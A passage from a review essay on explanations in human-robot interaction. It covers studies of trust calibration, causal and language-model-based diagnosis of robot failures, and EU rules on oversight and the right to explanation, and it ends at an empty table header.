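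The user also needs to know where the robot tends to fail. Ventura and colleagues gave 418 British adults one of five introductions to the software, and each person then judged 15 of its predictions. One introduction warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction. Only this warning affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the software's performance. Examples of confident or unconfident predictions made no clear difference. The support for disclosing limits is modest, because the effect on trust appeared with only three of the six performance measures the researchers tried. It did not appear on a general trust questionnaire.

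Citing the evidence behind a decision lets the user check it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, explanations that cited specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. A contrastive explanation, which identifies what would have changed the decision, shows the user which fact is most worth checking.

A display could show the shuttle's remote operator all this in a few lines: possible pedestrian, 55% confident; seen by the camera but not the laser scanner; camera unreliable on wet roads; would drive on if the camera image were clear. An operator who sees a wet, empty street on the live video has a good reason to send the shuttle on. If the display showed that the laser scanner had also detected something, the operator would have a reason to wait.

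### A scouting robot that explains its uncertainty

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested whether such information helps. Their simulated robot scouted buildings for a human partner and planned with a *partially observable Markov decision problem*, a standard mathematical model for choosing actions when sensors reveal only part of the situation. The researchers wrote sentence templates for each part of the model, and the robot filled them in with the current values.

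| Part of the model | What it represents | Example of a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The robot's possible decisions | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| State | Facts about the world, some of them hidden | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each outcome is | A 33% chance of injury without protective gear |
| Observations | What the sensors have registered | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
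| Observation function | How accurate the sensors are | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
| Reward | The robot's goals and their weights | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

The robot assigns a probability to each possible state of the building and updates it with every sensor reading. In an example with invented numbers, there is a 50% chance that gunmen are inside, and the camera misses them 30% of the time but never raises a false alarm. If the camera detects no gunmen, the probability that they are inside falls to (0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1), or 23%, so the robot is 77% confident that the building is safe. If its microphone then picks up hostile talk, which is three times as likely with gunmen inside as without, its confidence falls to 53%.

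The robot calculates the chance of injury by multiplying the probability of each state by the chance that an unprotected person would be hurt in it, then adding up the results. It then weighs its partner's health against the time lost to protective gear, and declares the building safe or dangerous, depending on which declaration has the higher expected reward.

In the experiment, participants recruited online searched eight buildings in each of three missions. Before they entered a building, the robot told them whether it was safe, and they decided whether to put on protective gear. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and as long to take off, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team then had to start the search again. The high-ability robot was always right, while the low-ability robot was wrong about 17% of the time. Its faulty camera missed gunmen, so it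 sometimes declared a dangerous building safe.

Each robot either gave only its verdict, added its confidence as a percentage, or added the readings from its chemical sensor, camera and microphone. These are the averages for the 140 people in the analysis:

| Robot and explanation | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
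| Low ability, none | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Low ability, confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Low ability, sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| High ability, none | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| High ability, confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| High ability, sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

Both explanations significantly improved people's decisions and mission success with the low-ability robot, but neither made a significant difference with the high-ability robot. People who got a verdict without an explanation from the low-ability robot would have done better by always following it, which would have made them right about 83% of the time.

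These averages also allow a rough estimate of overreliance. A decision is correct when someone follows a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one, so the share of recommendations followed minus the share of correct decisions equals the share of wrong recommendations accepted minus the share of wrong ones rejected. Without explanations, this difference is 2.3 points, and about 16.7 in every 100 recommendations were wrong, so people accepted about 9.5 of those and rejected 7.2. That is overreliance of 57%, with underreliance of 22%. Overreliance falls to about 28% and underreliance to 4% with confidence figures, and to about 34% and 9% with sensor readings. These figures are approximate, partly because teams that started again may have met some buildings more often than others. But they suggest that the explanations reduced both kinds of mistake, much as the informative one did in the invented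 example.

The trust ratings are less encouraging. Among people who received confidence figures, the robot with the broken camera scored 6.15 and the one that never erred scored 6.18. On those ratings alone, the explanations appear to have left people unable to tell a good robot from a bad one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the explaining robot more because it was more useful to them. This is plausible, since a scout that signals when it may be wrong is a better partner than one that errs without warning. But an explanation that was merely persuasive could have produced the same rise in trust.

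Some critics think explanations usually persuade users. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes the idea that explanations can calibrate trust as one of the field's false assumptions. It cites research in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and did not weigh its content.

A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), provides some evidence that the presence of an explanation is not enough to win trust. In one group, the robot reported only on its chemical sensor and camera. Users of the low-ability robot could learn from these reports that its camera was unreliable, but they had no way to tell whether gunmen were present. They trusted it no more than people who received no explanation (4.28 against 4.31) and made the correct decision only slightly more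 often (74.0% against 71.9%). Another version added the microphone, which gave people a second source to check the camera against. That version also omitted some advice about protective gear, so the comparison does not fully isolate the microphone's effect.

Another weakness of the design is that Wang and colleagues added the two successful explanations in a second round, after the two-sensor version had failed. Of the 100 people assigned to those explanations, 81 remained in the analysis, while nobody in the groups without explanations dropped out through incomplete data. If the people who left found the messages tedious, those who stayed may have been unusually attentive, which would exaggerate the benefit. People who saw only a percentage also felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, though the percentage didn't explain this. It could help them decide when to put on protective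 gear, but not work out that the camera needed repair.

### Justified trust and what the user already believes

Recent proposals put conditions on the robot as well as the user's attitude. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) defines *justified trust* as confidence in a robot that meets people's expectations of its capabilities and communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour. Neither capability nor communication is enough alone. Atf and Lewis adopt a related distinction between "trust enforcement", which presents selected facts to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which gives people what they need to decide for themselves.

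The same explanation can affect two people differently because they start with different beliefs. Atf and Lewis suggest that existing beliefs are one reason explanations sometimes fail to raise trust. Pagliarani and colleagues say that a person who trusts a robot too much should learn when it may fail, while one who trusts it too little should see what it can do. For example, a passenger who believes that a self-driving shuttle sees perfectly in fog needs to learn that it may not, whereas one who expects it to fail in fog may need to watch it stop safely.

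To choose between these explanations, the robot needs to estimate what the user believes. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others *theory of mind*. In *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat robot theory of mind as a form of explainable AI and test it to the same standard. They reviewed eight studies of theory of mind in human-robot interaction. All eight tested how people responded, but none examined whether the explanations matched the robot's internal reasoning. This matters here because a robot that can predict how a user will react to a message can also choose the message most likely to persuade her.

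### When the robot does not know its limits

A robot's explanation can warn of a likely error only if the robot can detect that the error is likely. Wang and colleagues' low-ability robot could report low confidence in some of its wrong verdicts because its other sensors still worked and contradicted the camera. If fog or a software fault had caused the same error in every sensor, the robot would have reported high confidence in a wrong verdict, and its explanation would have encouraged people to trust it.

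Checking this requires a record of the robot's performance. When the robot gives its confidence as 80%, it should be right about 80% of the time. To be useful, its confidence must also be lower for wrong decisions than for right ones. The robot in the invented example could attach "80% confident" to all 100 of its decisions, and the figure would match its overall accuracy but would not help the user find the 20 errors.

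*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which concerns AI agents in general rather than robots in particular, warns that agents' statements of confidence are often poorly calibrated and may mislead users. It proposes studying whether reliability estimates from testing would serve people better. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend checking whether a robot's confidence in its physical safety matches its performance in trials. If a robot predicts with 95% confidence that it will stay at least 20 centimetres from a person, it should come closer in no more than 5% of trials.

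Such tests also go out of date. A software update may make a robot more capable than its owner learned to expect in the first week, or its joints may wear out while she trusts it more because nothing has gone wrong. If a language model writes the explanations, they may also be unfaithful, as Mazzola and colleagues note.

### When the user has no time

Wang and colleagues' participants could read each message before they chose what to do and had nothing else to supervise, whereas the shuttle's operator supervises a dozen vehicles and has a few seconds to decide. Lee and See concluded from earlier research that designers must fit the amount of information to the time available for the decision. Nayyar and colleagues (2020) warn that a guide robot's explanations might slow people down in an evacuation and so increase the danger. They add that emergency workers train to avoid conversation for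 this reason.

One answer is to do most of the explaining in advance. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend first sessions in which users experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. They also recommend standard signals for what a robot can and cannot do, which people could learn once, like traffic signals, and recognise on any robot. People may not learn a robot's limits from ordinary use, so this would take deliberate teaching. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that trust became better calibrated as people worked through the 15 skin-lesion cases, though 15 cases is a short period and the people were not supervising a robot.

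Some decisions must be made too quickly for an operator to respond even to a familiar signal. Lee and See recommend giving the automation final authority over some of these. If the shuttle has half a second to brake for a child, its operator can't usefully accept or reject the decision, however well he understands when to trust the shuttle.

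## The view that explanations are for finding and correcting faults

Many engineers and operators consider an explanation worthwhile if it helps them find and repair a fault in the robot, regardless of its effect on trust. By this standard, the confidence figures from Wang and colleagues' scouting robot fall short, because they did not show that its camera was faulty.

A practical advantage of this view is that an explanation can be tested without a questionnaire, by checking whether the robot stops failing after a repair. The view also fits existing practice. In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) review how robots can explain themselves and name debugging and settling liability among the usual purposes of explaining a robot's plan. The methods below start from a known failure, and detecting a fault that nobody suspected is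 a separate problem.

### Failure, cause and repair

Research on robot failures often fails to distinguish between naming a failure, finding its cause and repairing it. When a driverless shuttle brakes for nothing on an empty street, anyone watching the video can name the failure. Finding the cause, such as perception software that mistakes wet asphalt for a pedestrian, takes more work. A repair would prevent this mistake across the whole fleet without making the software miss real pedestrians.

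Recovering from a failure is easier than repairing the fault behind it. The remote operator can recover by sending the shuttle on, but the next shuttle to reach the wet patch will brake too. Many of the success rates reported in this field measure only recovery.

### Searching for the nearest success

In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) explain a failure by comparing it with the most similar attempt that would probably have succeeded. This requires a model of what makes the task succeed, so they simulated 20,000 attempts to stack one 5-centimetre cube on another. The simulator randomly varied the upper cube's offset from the centre, the height from which the robot dropped it, and the colours of both cubes. Because these values were random, no hidden factor could have influenced both the settings and the result, so a link between the offset and success reflects cause and effect.

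An algorithm learned a *causal Bayesian network* from these attempts, a diagram showing which variables affect others, with a table of probabilities attached. The offsets and the drop height affected success, but the colours did not.

In an example with invented numbers, a robot drops a cube from high up and slightly off centre, and the cube falls onto the table. The model gives these chances of success for each combination of height and offset:

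| Sideways offset | Low drop | Medium drop | High drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 93% | 72% |
| Slight | 88% | 64% | 40% |
| Large | 25% | 12% | 4% |

The search starts from the failed attempt, which had a 40% chance of success. It first checks the combinations one step away: a medium drop with the same offset (64%), a high drop with no offset (72%) and a high drop with a large offset (4%). None exceeds the 80% that Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro require to count a combination as a success.

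The search then checks combinations two steps away, where two pass the threshold: a low drop with the same offset (88%) and a medium drop with no offset (93%). It stops at whichever it finds first, so the order in which it tries the variables determines whether the robot reports that it dropped the cube from too high, or from too high and too far to the side.

In one of Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's examples, releasing the cube from lower down or moving it sideways would each have been enough to prevent the failure, but the robot reported only that "the upper cube was stacked too high". An engineer could use that explanation to correct the fault, but could easily take the height for the only cause.

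The researchers checked the model on two real robots, making five attempts at each of 36 combinations of offset and height. The predicted success rates matched the real ones with a score of 71% for one robot and 69% for the other. In a second task, dropping a ball into a container, the score was 72%. These scores do not measure how often the model's explanations were right.

The simulation matched real results least well for higher drops, because real stacks began to fail at about 2 to 3.5 centimetres, lower than in the simulation. In the example above, the model recommended lowering the drop from 5 centimetres to between 3.2 and 4.5 and predicted a 91% chance of success, but that correction might well have failed on a real table.

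Marfil and colleagues place this method on the middle rung of Pearl and Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". The bottom rung is noticing patterns, the middle is predicting the effects of an action, and the top is imagining how a particular event would have gone if something had been different. The classification seems right, because the 88% in the invented table is the success rate of all low drops with a slight offset and doesn't show whether this particular cube would have stayed put.

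The method also finds only causes that its designers thought to include. For example, the model has no variable for a worn gripper twisting the cube as it lets go. Even a correct explanation may not identify the fault an engineer needs to fix. "Too far to the left" describes where the robot put the cube, but the engineer still has to discover that a badly calibrated camera made it aim there.

A follow-up, *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022), extends the model to several actions, so it can trace the fall of a three-cube tower to the placing of the first cube. The robot also uses the model to choose a corrective action before anything falls. This prevented about 75% of failures in the three-cube task.

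### Summarising the robot's records for a language model

Learning a causal model takes thousands of simulated attempts at each task. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) instead works from the record of a single failed attempt. It condenses this record into a three-layer summary and then queries a language model about it.

The lowest layer turns camera images, depth readings and sound into a list of objects, their states and their relative positions, such as an apple inside a bowl. The middle layer keeps only the moments when something changed and describes each in a line or two of text. The top layer keeps only the situation at the end of each step in the robot's plan.

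The system starts with the top layer and queries the language model about whether the robot achieved the aim of each step. In one example, a robot has to boil water. It picks up a pot, fills it at the sink and sets off for the stove. The model classifies each step as successful until the robot tries to put the pot on the burner with an empty gripper. The system then gives the model the middle layer up to that moment, which shows that the microphone picked up the sound of something dropping eight seconds earlier and that the gripper was empty from then on. The model infers that the robot dropped the pot on the way.

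If the robot completes every step and the task still fails, the system looks for the error in the plan. In another version of the task, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner but switched on the second. The system then passes the explanation to a language-based planner, which proposes switching off the second burner and switching on the fourth.

Liu and colleagues tested the system, with GPT-4 as the language model, on 100 failures that they had deliberately introduced in a simulated home.

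| Type of failure | Cause explained correctly | Task completed after a correction guided by the explanation | Task completed after a correction without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, such as dropping the pot | 88.4% | 79.1% | 41.9% |
| Planning, such as using the wrong burner | 84.2% | 80.7% | 56.1% |

Together, these percentages give about 80 tasks rescued with an explanation and 50 without. This is some of the most direct evidence that an explanation can lead to a correction, because the planner had the same goal and the same description of the final scene in both cases. When a cup was blocking a coffee machine, for example, the planner with the explanation moved the cup first, while the planner without it repeated the original plan.

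However, better explanations did not always lead to better corrections. A version of the system that used only the top layer explained 77% of execution failures correctly, but only 51% of its corrections worked. When a language model wrote the summary instead, only 56% of the explanations were correct, but 65% of the corrections worked.

The simulator also supplied perfect information about which objects were present and what state they were in. On 30 failures of a remotely operated real robot arm, the system correctly explained 69% of execution failures and 79% of planning failures. When the researchers removed the sound, the figure for execution failures fell to 50%. They did not test corrections on the real arm. They also acknowledge that the system is weaker on low-level control failures, since its summary records where objects are but very little about how the arm is moving.

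### A separate explainer for each part of the robot

A question such as "Why didn't you bring it?" doesn't show which part of a robot's software went wrong. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each part its own explainer and adds a selector that chooses which one answers. If the robot's plan was invalid or one of its skills failed, the selector uses the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question.

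The explainers can use different methods. On Love and colleagues' home-assistance robot, a language model generates explanations from the navigation logs, and a fixed sentence explains the one known fault in the speech software. A causal model explains failures in asking people for help, and a standard tool for ranking a model's inputs explains why the robot recommended a particular pizza.

The researchers staged 20 kinds of situation in a studio apartment, such as an obstacle in the robot's path or a person who agreed to help but never confirmed doing so. With three versions of each instruction and three of each question, this produced 180 explanations. For comparison, they gave a single language model all the same logs and settings. They also tried running every explainer and merging the answers.

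| Method | Root cause found | Answer included a false statement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One selected explainer | 97% | 7% | 1.7 seconds |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 10.1 seconds |
| One language model with all the logs | 73% | 28% | 7.9 seconds |

The merged answers show how extra information can lead to a wrong diagnosis. When the robot had not moved because it was plugged into its charger, the merged answer gave this cause but falsely added that the robot's plan had been wrong. An engineer who believed the addition would have looked for a fault in a planner that was working properly.

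The test favours the new design in some ways. Three of the researchers scored the answers, though they did not know which method had produced each one. The navigation explainer came with a list of example failures, so the test shows more about recognising familiar faults than about discovering new ones. The single language model, small enough to run on a home computer, was competitive in explaining navigation and planning. It was weak mainly at explaining failures in asking people for help, which made up eight of the 20 situations. Love and colleagues have not yet tested whether users benefit from the explanations, and they leave recovery and corrective advice to future work.

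### Whether non-experts can use the explanation

A robot that stops in someone's kitchen may need help from a person nearby. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested which kinds of explanation help such a person identify the cause of a failure and the remedy, and scored the two separately.

The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who made no mistakes in the first round, assuming they were not novices. Participants watched a simulated robot fail to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They diagnosed six failures without help, then were divided into five groups to diagnose 12 more. One group still received no explanation. Another was told only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not find the object. The other three groups were also told the context (the object was hidden from view), the last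 successful action (the robot had finished scanning), or both.

People who were told the context improved significantly more at identifying the cause than people who were given no explanation or were told only which action had failed. Telling people the last successful action was also better than giving no explanation. Das and colleagues concluded that the fullest explanation was the best, particularly for faults inside the robot, which people could not see.

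The evidence about remedies was weaker. People who learned the context or the last successful action chose better remedies than people with no explanation, but neither kind of information had a statistically significant effect overall. This is surprising, since each cause in the study had exactly one remedy. Perhaps people could tell that an object was out of reach without knowing what the robot needed from them. With only 13 to 15 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

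Das and colleagues then trained a neural network on failures in the kitchen to write the fullest kind of explanation automatically. It was right about 82% of the time in a simulated office. In a second study, with 41 participants, the network's explanations made people significantly better at identifying causes. Their effect on identifying remedies fell just short of statistical significance, while hand-written explanations had a barely significant effect.

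To train the network, people had to label each example of a failure with its cause. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro object that such labels are expensive. Their own method needs only a record of whether each attempt succeeded.

### Correcting vision-language-action models

The success rates of these earlier systems are now mostly of historical interest. REFLECT, for example, relied on a plan with named steps, which a vision-language-action model may not have. Several newer systems therefore use a second model to diagnose the robot's failures from video and send it corrections.

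Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboFAC*, trained such a model on thousands of failed attempts in simulation. They then used it to supervise a real robot arm as it pushed, pulled, placed and stacked cubes. The arm had up to five attempts at each task. In one condition it tried again without a diagnosis, so the experiment separates the effect of a diagnosis from the effect of another attempt.

| Help between attempts | Success within five attempts |
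|---|---|
| None | 47.5% |
| Untrained version of the same model | 50.0% |
| Trained model, advice about which steps to take | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% |
| Trained model, directions for moving the gripper | 61.3% |

With repeated attempts alone, the arm succeeded 47.5% of the time. Directions for moving the gripper raised that by almost 14 points, while advice about the steps of the task raised it by only 2.5. Ye and colleagues conclude that most failures came from inaccurate movements, not from misunderstanding the task. The arm usually moved in the direction it was given but followed exact distances poorly. Each task's score is a multiple of five points, which suggests 20 trials per task. The gain of almost 14 points would then be 11 extra successes in 80 trials, so some of it may be due to chance.

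Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, trained a supervising model that draws arrows and other symbols on the camera image to show the arm where to go. In 63 trials on a real robot, the two versions of the policy without the supervising model succeeded 32 and 33 times, while the two versions with it succeeded 46 and 47 times. The study did not test a robot that stopped and tried again without a diagnosis, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

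Zeng and colleagues also tested how well 16 general-purpose and robotics models could detect a failure in videos of real robots and find its cause. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, correctly judged whether the task had succeeded in about 93% of cases. But GPT-4o identified the step where the failure began in only 14% of cases, and Gemini in 33%. About 87% of the recordings in the full dataset are failures, so if the test had a similar mix, a model that always answered "failed" would have been nearly as accurate as these two at judging success. The researchers' own model found the right step 93% of the time, though it had trained on recordings from the same collection.

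*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (March 2026) makes a related complaint that earlier work reasons about failures only coarsely, without giving corrections that a robot arm could follow.

A plausible diagnosis can also lead to the wrong correction. *Which Hand Was Late?* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) simulated a robot that unlocks a door by turning a key with one hand while pushing with the other. If the hand with the key is late, the sensors on the pushing hand give the same readings as when the push is too weak. A diagnosis based on those sensors would make the robot push harder, even though it needed to turn the key earlier.

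In some failures, the key was late and the push was too weak. Sensor readings could not reveal the weak push because the force needed to open the door was unknown. The researchers replayed 386 failures to see which corrections would work. A strategy based on a single cause repaired 211 within two attempts. Another strategy corrected the most likely cause and, if that failed, corrected both timing and force. It repaired 297, as many as a strategy given the true cause from the start. Knowing the true cause mainly saved time by raising the number of failures repaired at the first attempt from 200 to 289. An explanation that includes uncertainty about the cause can therefore be nearly as good as a complete one for somebody who only wants the door open.

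Bonin and colleagues also found that the usefulness of a model's diagnosis could depend on how the question was worded. They asked a vision-language model in three ways whether a particular hand had been late. With one wording it distinguished the late cases from the others almost perfectly, and with another it did no better than guessing. Whether a model's account of a failure matches what happened inside the robot is a separate question.

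### Making a repair last

Nearly all of these results concern recovering from a failure during a task. A robot that drops a pot, works out why and picks it up again may drop the next pot in the same way. Preventing this requires changing the robot's software, training or hardware.

*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult it can be to correct faults in learned policies. The researchers collected 2,178 situations in which robot models had failed in simulation without deliberate interference. OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, completed 97.6% of one set of tasks from a normal start but only 15.6% when it started after a failure. Retraining it with 3,184 recoveries performed by human operators raised its success rate after a failure only to 17.8%.

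The retraining also had mixed effects on ordinary performance. From a normal start, the model's success rate rose slightly on two sets of tasks and fell slightly on the other two. The largest change was a drop from 94.5% to 91.6%. These changes show why, after a repair, engineers should retest everything the robot could already do. The result also shows that collecting failures and correct responses to them may not be enough for a lasting repair. It does not show that explanations fail to produce lasting repairs, because the model learned from demonstrations and received no explanations.

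Some recent systems use a diagnosis to decide what the robot should learn next. In *FLARE*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a model to search videos of failures for situations missing from the robot's training. They then collect demonstrations of a few "reset" skills, which return the scene to a state from which the robot can continue. They report significantly better results on difficult manipulation tasks. The robot can reuse these skills in later attempts, but they deal with the consequences of a mistake and do not prevent it.

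*Zetta ζ* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches for faults more as an engineer would, inspecting the robot's system in a fixed order. It starts with the success criterion, since the robot may have done the task correctly and failed only because the criterion was badly written. It then checks the software that monitors the robot, the recorded positions of objects, the planning and control, the recovery procedure and finally individual settings. Before specifying a repair, the agent checks whether the same cause explains other failures of the same kind, which makes an engineer less likely to redesign a gripper because the robot dropped one object by chance.

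### Whether logs and replay are enough

Some engineers may object that they do not need explanations. If a robot records its sensor readings, internal messages and commands, they can replay a failure and change one thing at a time to find which change prevents it. A log also would not include a nonexistent planner fault, as HEXAR's merged explanation did.

Bonin and colleagues show that replay can establish the cause of a failure without a language model. Their simulator reproduced every attempt exactly. They replayed each of the 119 failures with two causes with the late hand on time, with a lower force needed to open the door, and with both changes. Correcting the timing alone opened the door in only three cases, lowering the force alone opened it in none, and making both changes opened it in all 119.

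Defenders of explanations can reply that this kind of replay is a way to produce them. "The door would have opened if the hand had been on time and less force had been needed" is a contrastive explanation, and Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's method automates a similar search. In their view, logs and replay supply the evidence, and the explanation is the conclusion somebody draws from it. An engineer with ten failures and a week to study them may prefer to draw that conclusion herself, but one with thousands of failures needs software to sort them and suggest where to look. The owner of a household robot can't read the logs at all.

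The HEXAR experiment partly supports this reply. A language model with all the logs missed the root cause in about a quarter of cases, so having the right information did not guarantee the right diagnosis. But the experiment compared two automatic explainers. None of the studies described here tests whether engineers with logs, replay and an explanation find faults faster than engineers with only logs and replay, and whether fewer of those faults return. Such a test would come closest to settling the dispute.

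Replay is also less exact outside a simulator. A real cube may bounce differently the second time, and a dropped pot leaves water on the floor. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), which uses failures to improve vision-language-action models, replays a robot's recorded actions up to the stage where the attempt failed. It then checks whether the reconstructed scene matches the original closely enough, and sends the case back for inspection if it doesn't. With a learned policy, replay may show that the robot reliably repeats a mistake without showing what in the camera image triggers it. An engineer has to alter the image and run the policy again to find out.

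## The view that explanations are for oversight and accountability

Lawyers, regulators and standards bodies usually consider explanations in the context of disputes and accidents. In their view, someone must be able to supervise a robot, challenge its decisions and establish who was responsible when it harms somebody. They value an explanation that makes this possible even if it doesn't increase users' trust or help engineers repair the robot faster.

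The argument rests on an imbalance of knowledge, since the company that built a robot can inspect its software, while the worker beside it or the driver behind it usually cannot. Writing about automated decisions in general, European consumer groups argue in BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who don't know why a system decided against them cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, likewise says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

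Oversight can take place before, during or long after harm occurs, and the information needed depends on the timing. The driverless shuttle's remote operator may not need a reason if he can see the danger on the video. Someone whose request a machine has refused needs reasons she can understand and dispute, but she can wait days for them. An accident investigator needs the evidence itself, including evidence the company would prefer not to disclose, and the company's own explanation can't replace it.

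### Supervising a machine in use

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on supervising AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13, in the European Commission's text following amendments in 2026, covers what the supplier must tell a "deployer", the organisation or professional using the system. The system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state how accurate it is, which foreseeable circumstances could reduce that accuracy, and how to collect and interpret its logs.

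Article 13 requires much less explanation of individual decisions. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A supplier whose system has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe, as long as deployers can interpret the output. The article also does little for the owner of a household robot, because someone using AI for purely personal purposes is not a deployer under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

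Article 14, also in the European Commission's edition, covers the people who supervise the system. The supplier must enable them to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. These are design requirements, and a display can formally meet them without evidence that a tired operator will notice an error.

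Neither article applies yet. The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, but the amended dates in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpone the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

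Because of the same amendments, Articles 13 and 14 no longer apply directly to most robots. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved machinery to a part of Annex I where only a few articles of the Act apply. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI which protects workers from injury should remain under the Act's strict rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) is more neutral, noting that lawmakers intended to reorganise the duties, not abolish them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

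The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous machinery with "self-evolving" behaviour to communicate to operators, where relevant, "what it is going to do and why" in a way they can understand. This is closer to a legal duty to explain a robot's actions than anything in Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act. The regulation lists the requirement among its ergonomic principles, alongside comfortable postures and avoiding work that requires long periods of concentrated monitoring.

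The duty has two weak points. A manufacturer might argue that a neural network whose weights stay fixed after sale is not self-evolving. The regulation also requires manufacturers only to come as close as possible to objectives that the state of the art may make unattainable. For a robot run by a vision-language-action model, it is fairly easy to display what the robot will do, but a manufacturer could plausibly say that nobody can yet state why with confidence.

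For autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts, the regulation describes remote supervision in more detail. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and an alert when a dangerous situation is present or approaching. The supervisor may stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see its working area, directly or by camera. The machine must not be able to operate when this supervisory function is off. These supervision rules do not require the machine to give the supervisor reasons.

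### A right to reasons

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that the person consents to or that a contract requires. Even in these cases, the company must let them obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

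It was uncertain what counted as meaningful until February 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit standing too weak. The credit agency told her little more than that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information even implied that her credit was very good.

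The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because she could not be expected to follow them. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that, in a case like hers, it might be enough to say how much different personal data would have changed the result.

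In researchers' terms, the Court asked for a faithful explanation and accepted a contrastive one, but a contrastive explanation can fail to be faithful. For example, a company could try different inputs and truthfully tell an applicant that she would have passed with a longer employment history, without knowing how the model used any of those inputs. The ruling leaves some room for argument about whether that would describe the principles "actually applied". It clearly rules out the sort of account CK received, which did not match the decision.

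The agency had also argued that the information was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company which considers the information protected must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. A country may not make a general rule that denies access to trade secrets. The same arrangement would work well for robots, since an outside expert could check the software without publishing it.

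Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Under the text published by the European Commission, the right applies to most uses listed in Annex III, and only where the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It can cover decisions that a person made using an AI system's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An opinion article published by AlgoSoc gives this as one reason its practical effect will probably be limited.

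The starting date of Article 86 is unclear. The article is not among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk under Annex III do not apply until December 2027. A company could therefore argue that it does not have to provide explanations before then.

These rights rarely apply to a robot's movements. If the shuttle brakes and the car behind hits it, the other driver probably has no right under either law to learn why it braked, because the software has not assessed her or decided anything about her legal position. The rights can apply when a robot's output is used in a decision about a person. If a warehouse system recorded how quickly an employee worked beside its robots and the employer dismissed him based on its scores, Article 86 could entitle him to an explanation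 of the dismissal, but not of how a robot arm moved.

| Example | Do Articles 13 and 14 apply directly? | Other main rules |
|---|---|---|
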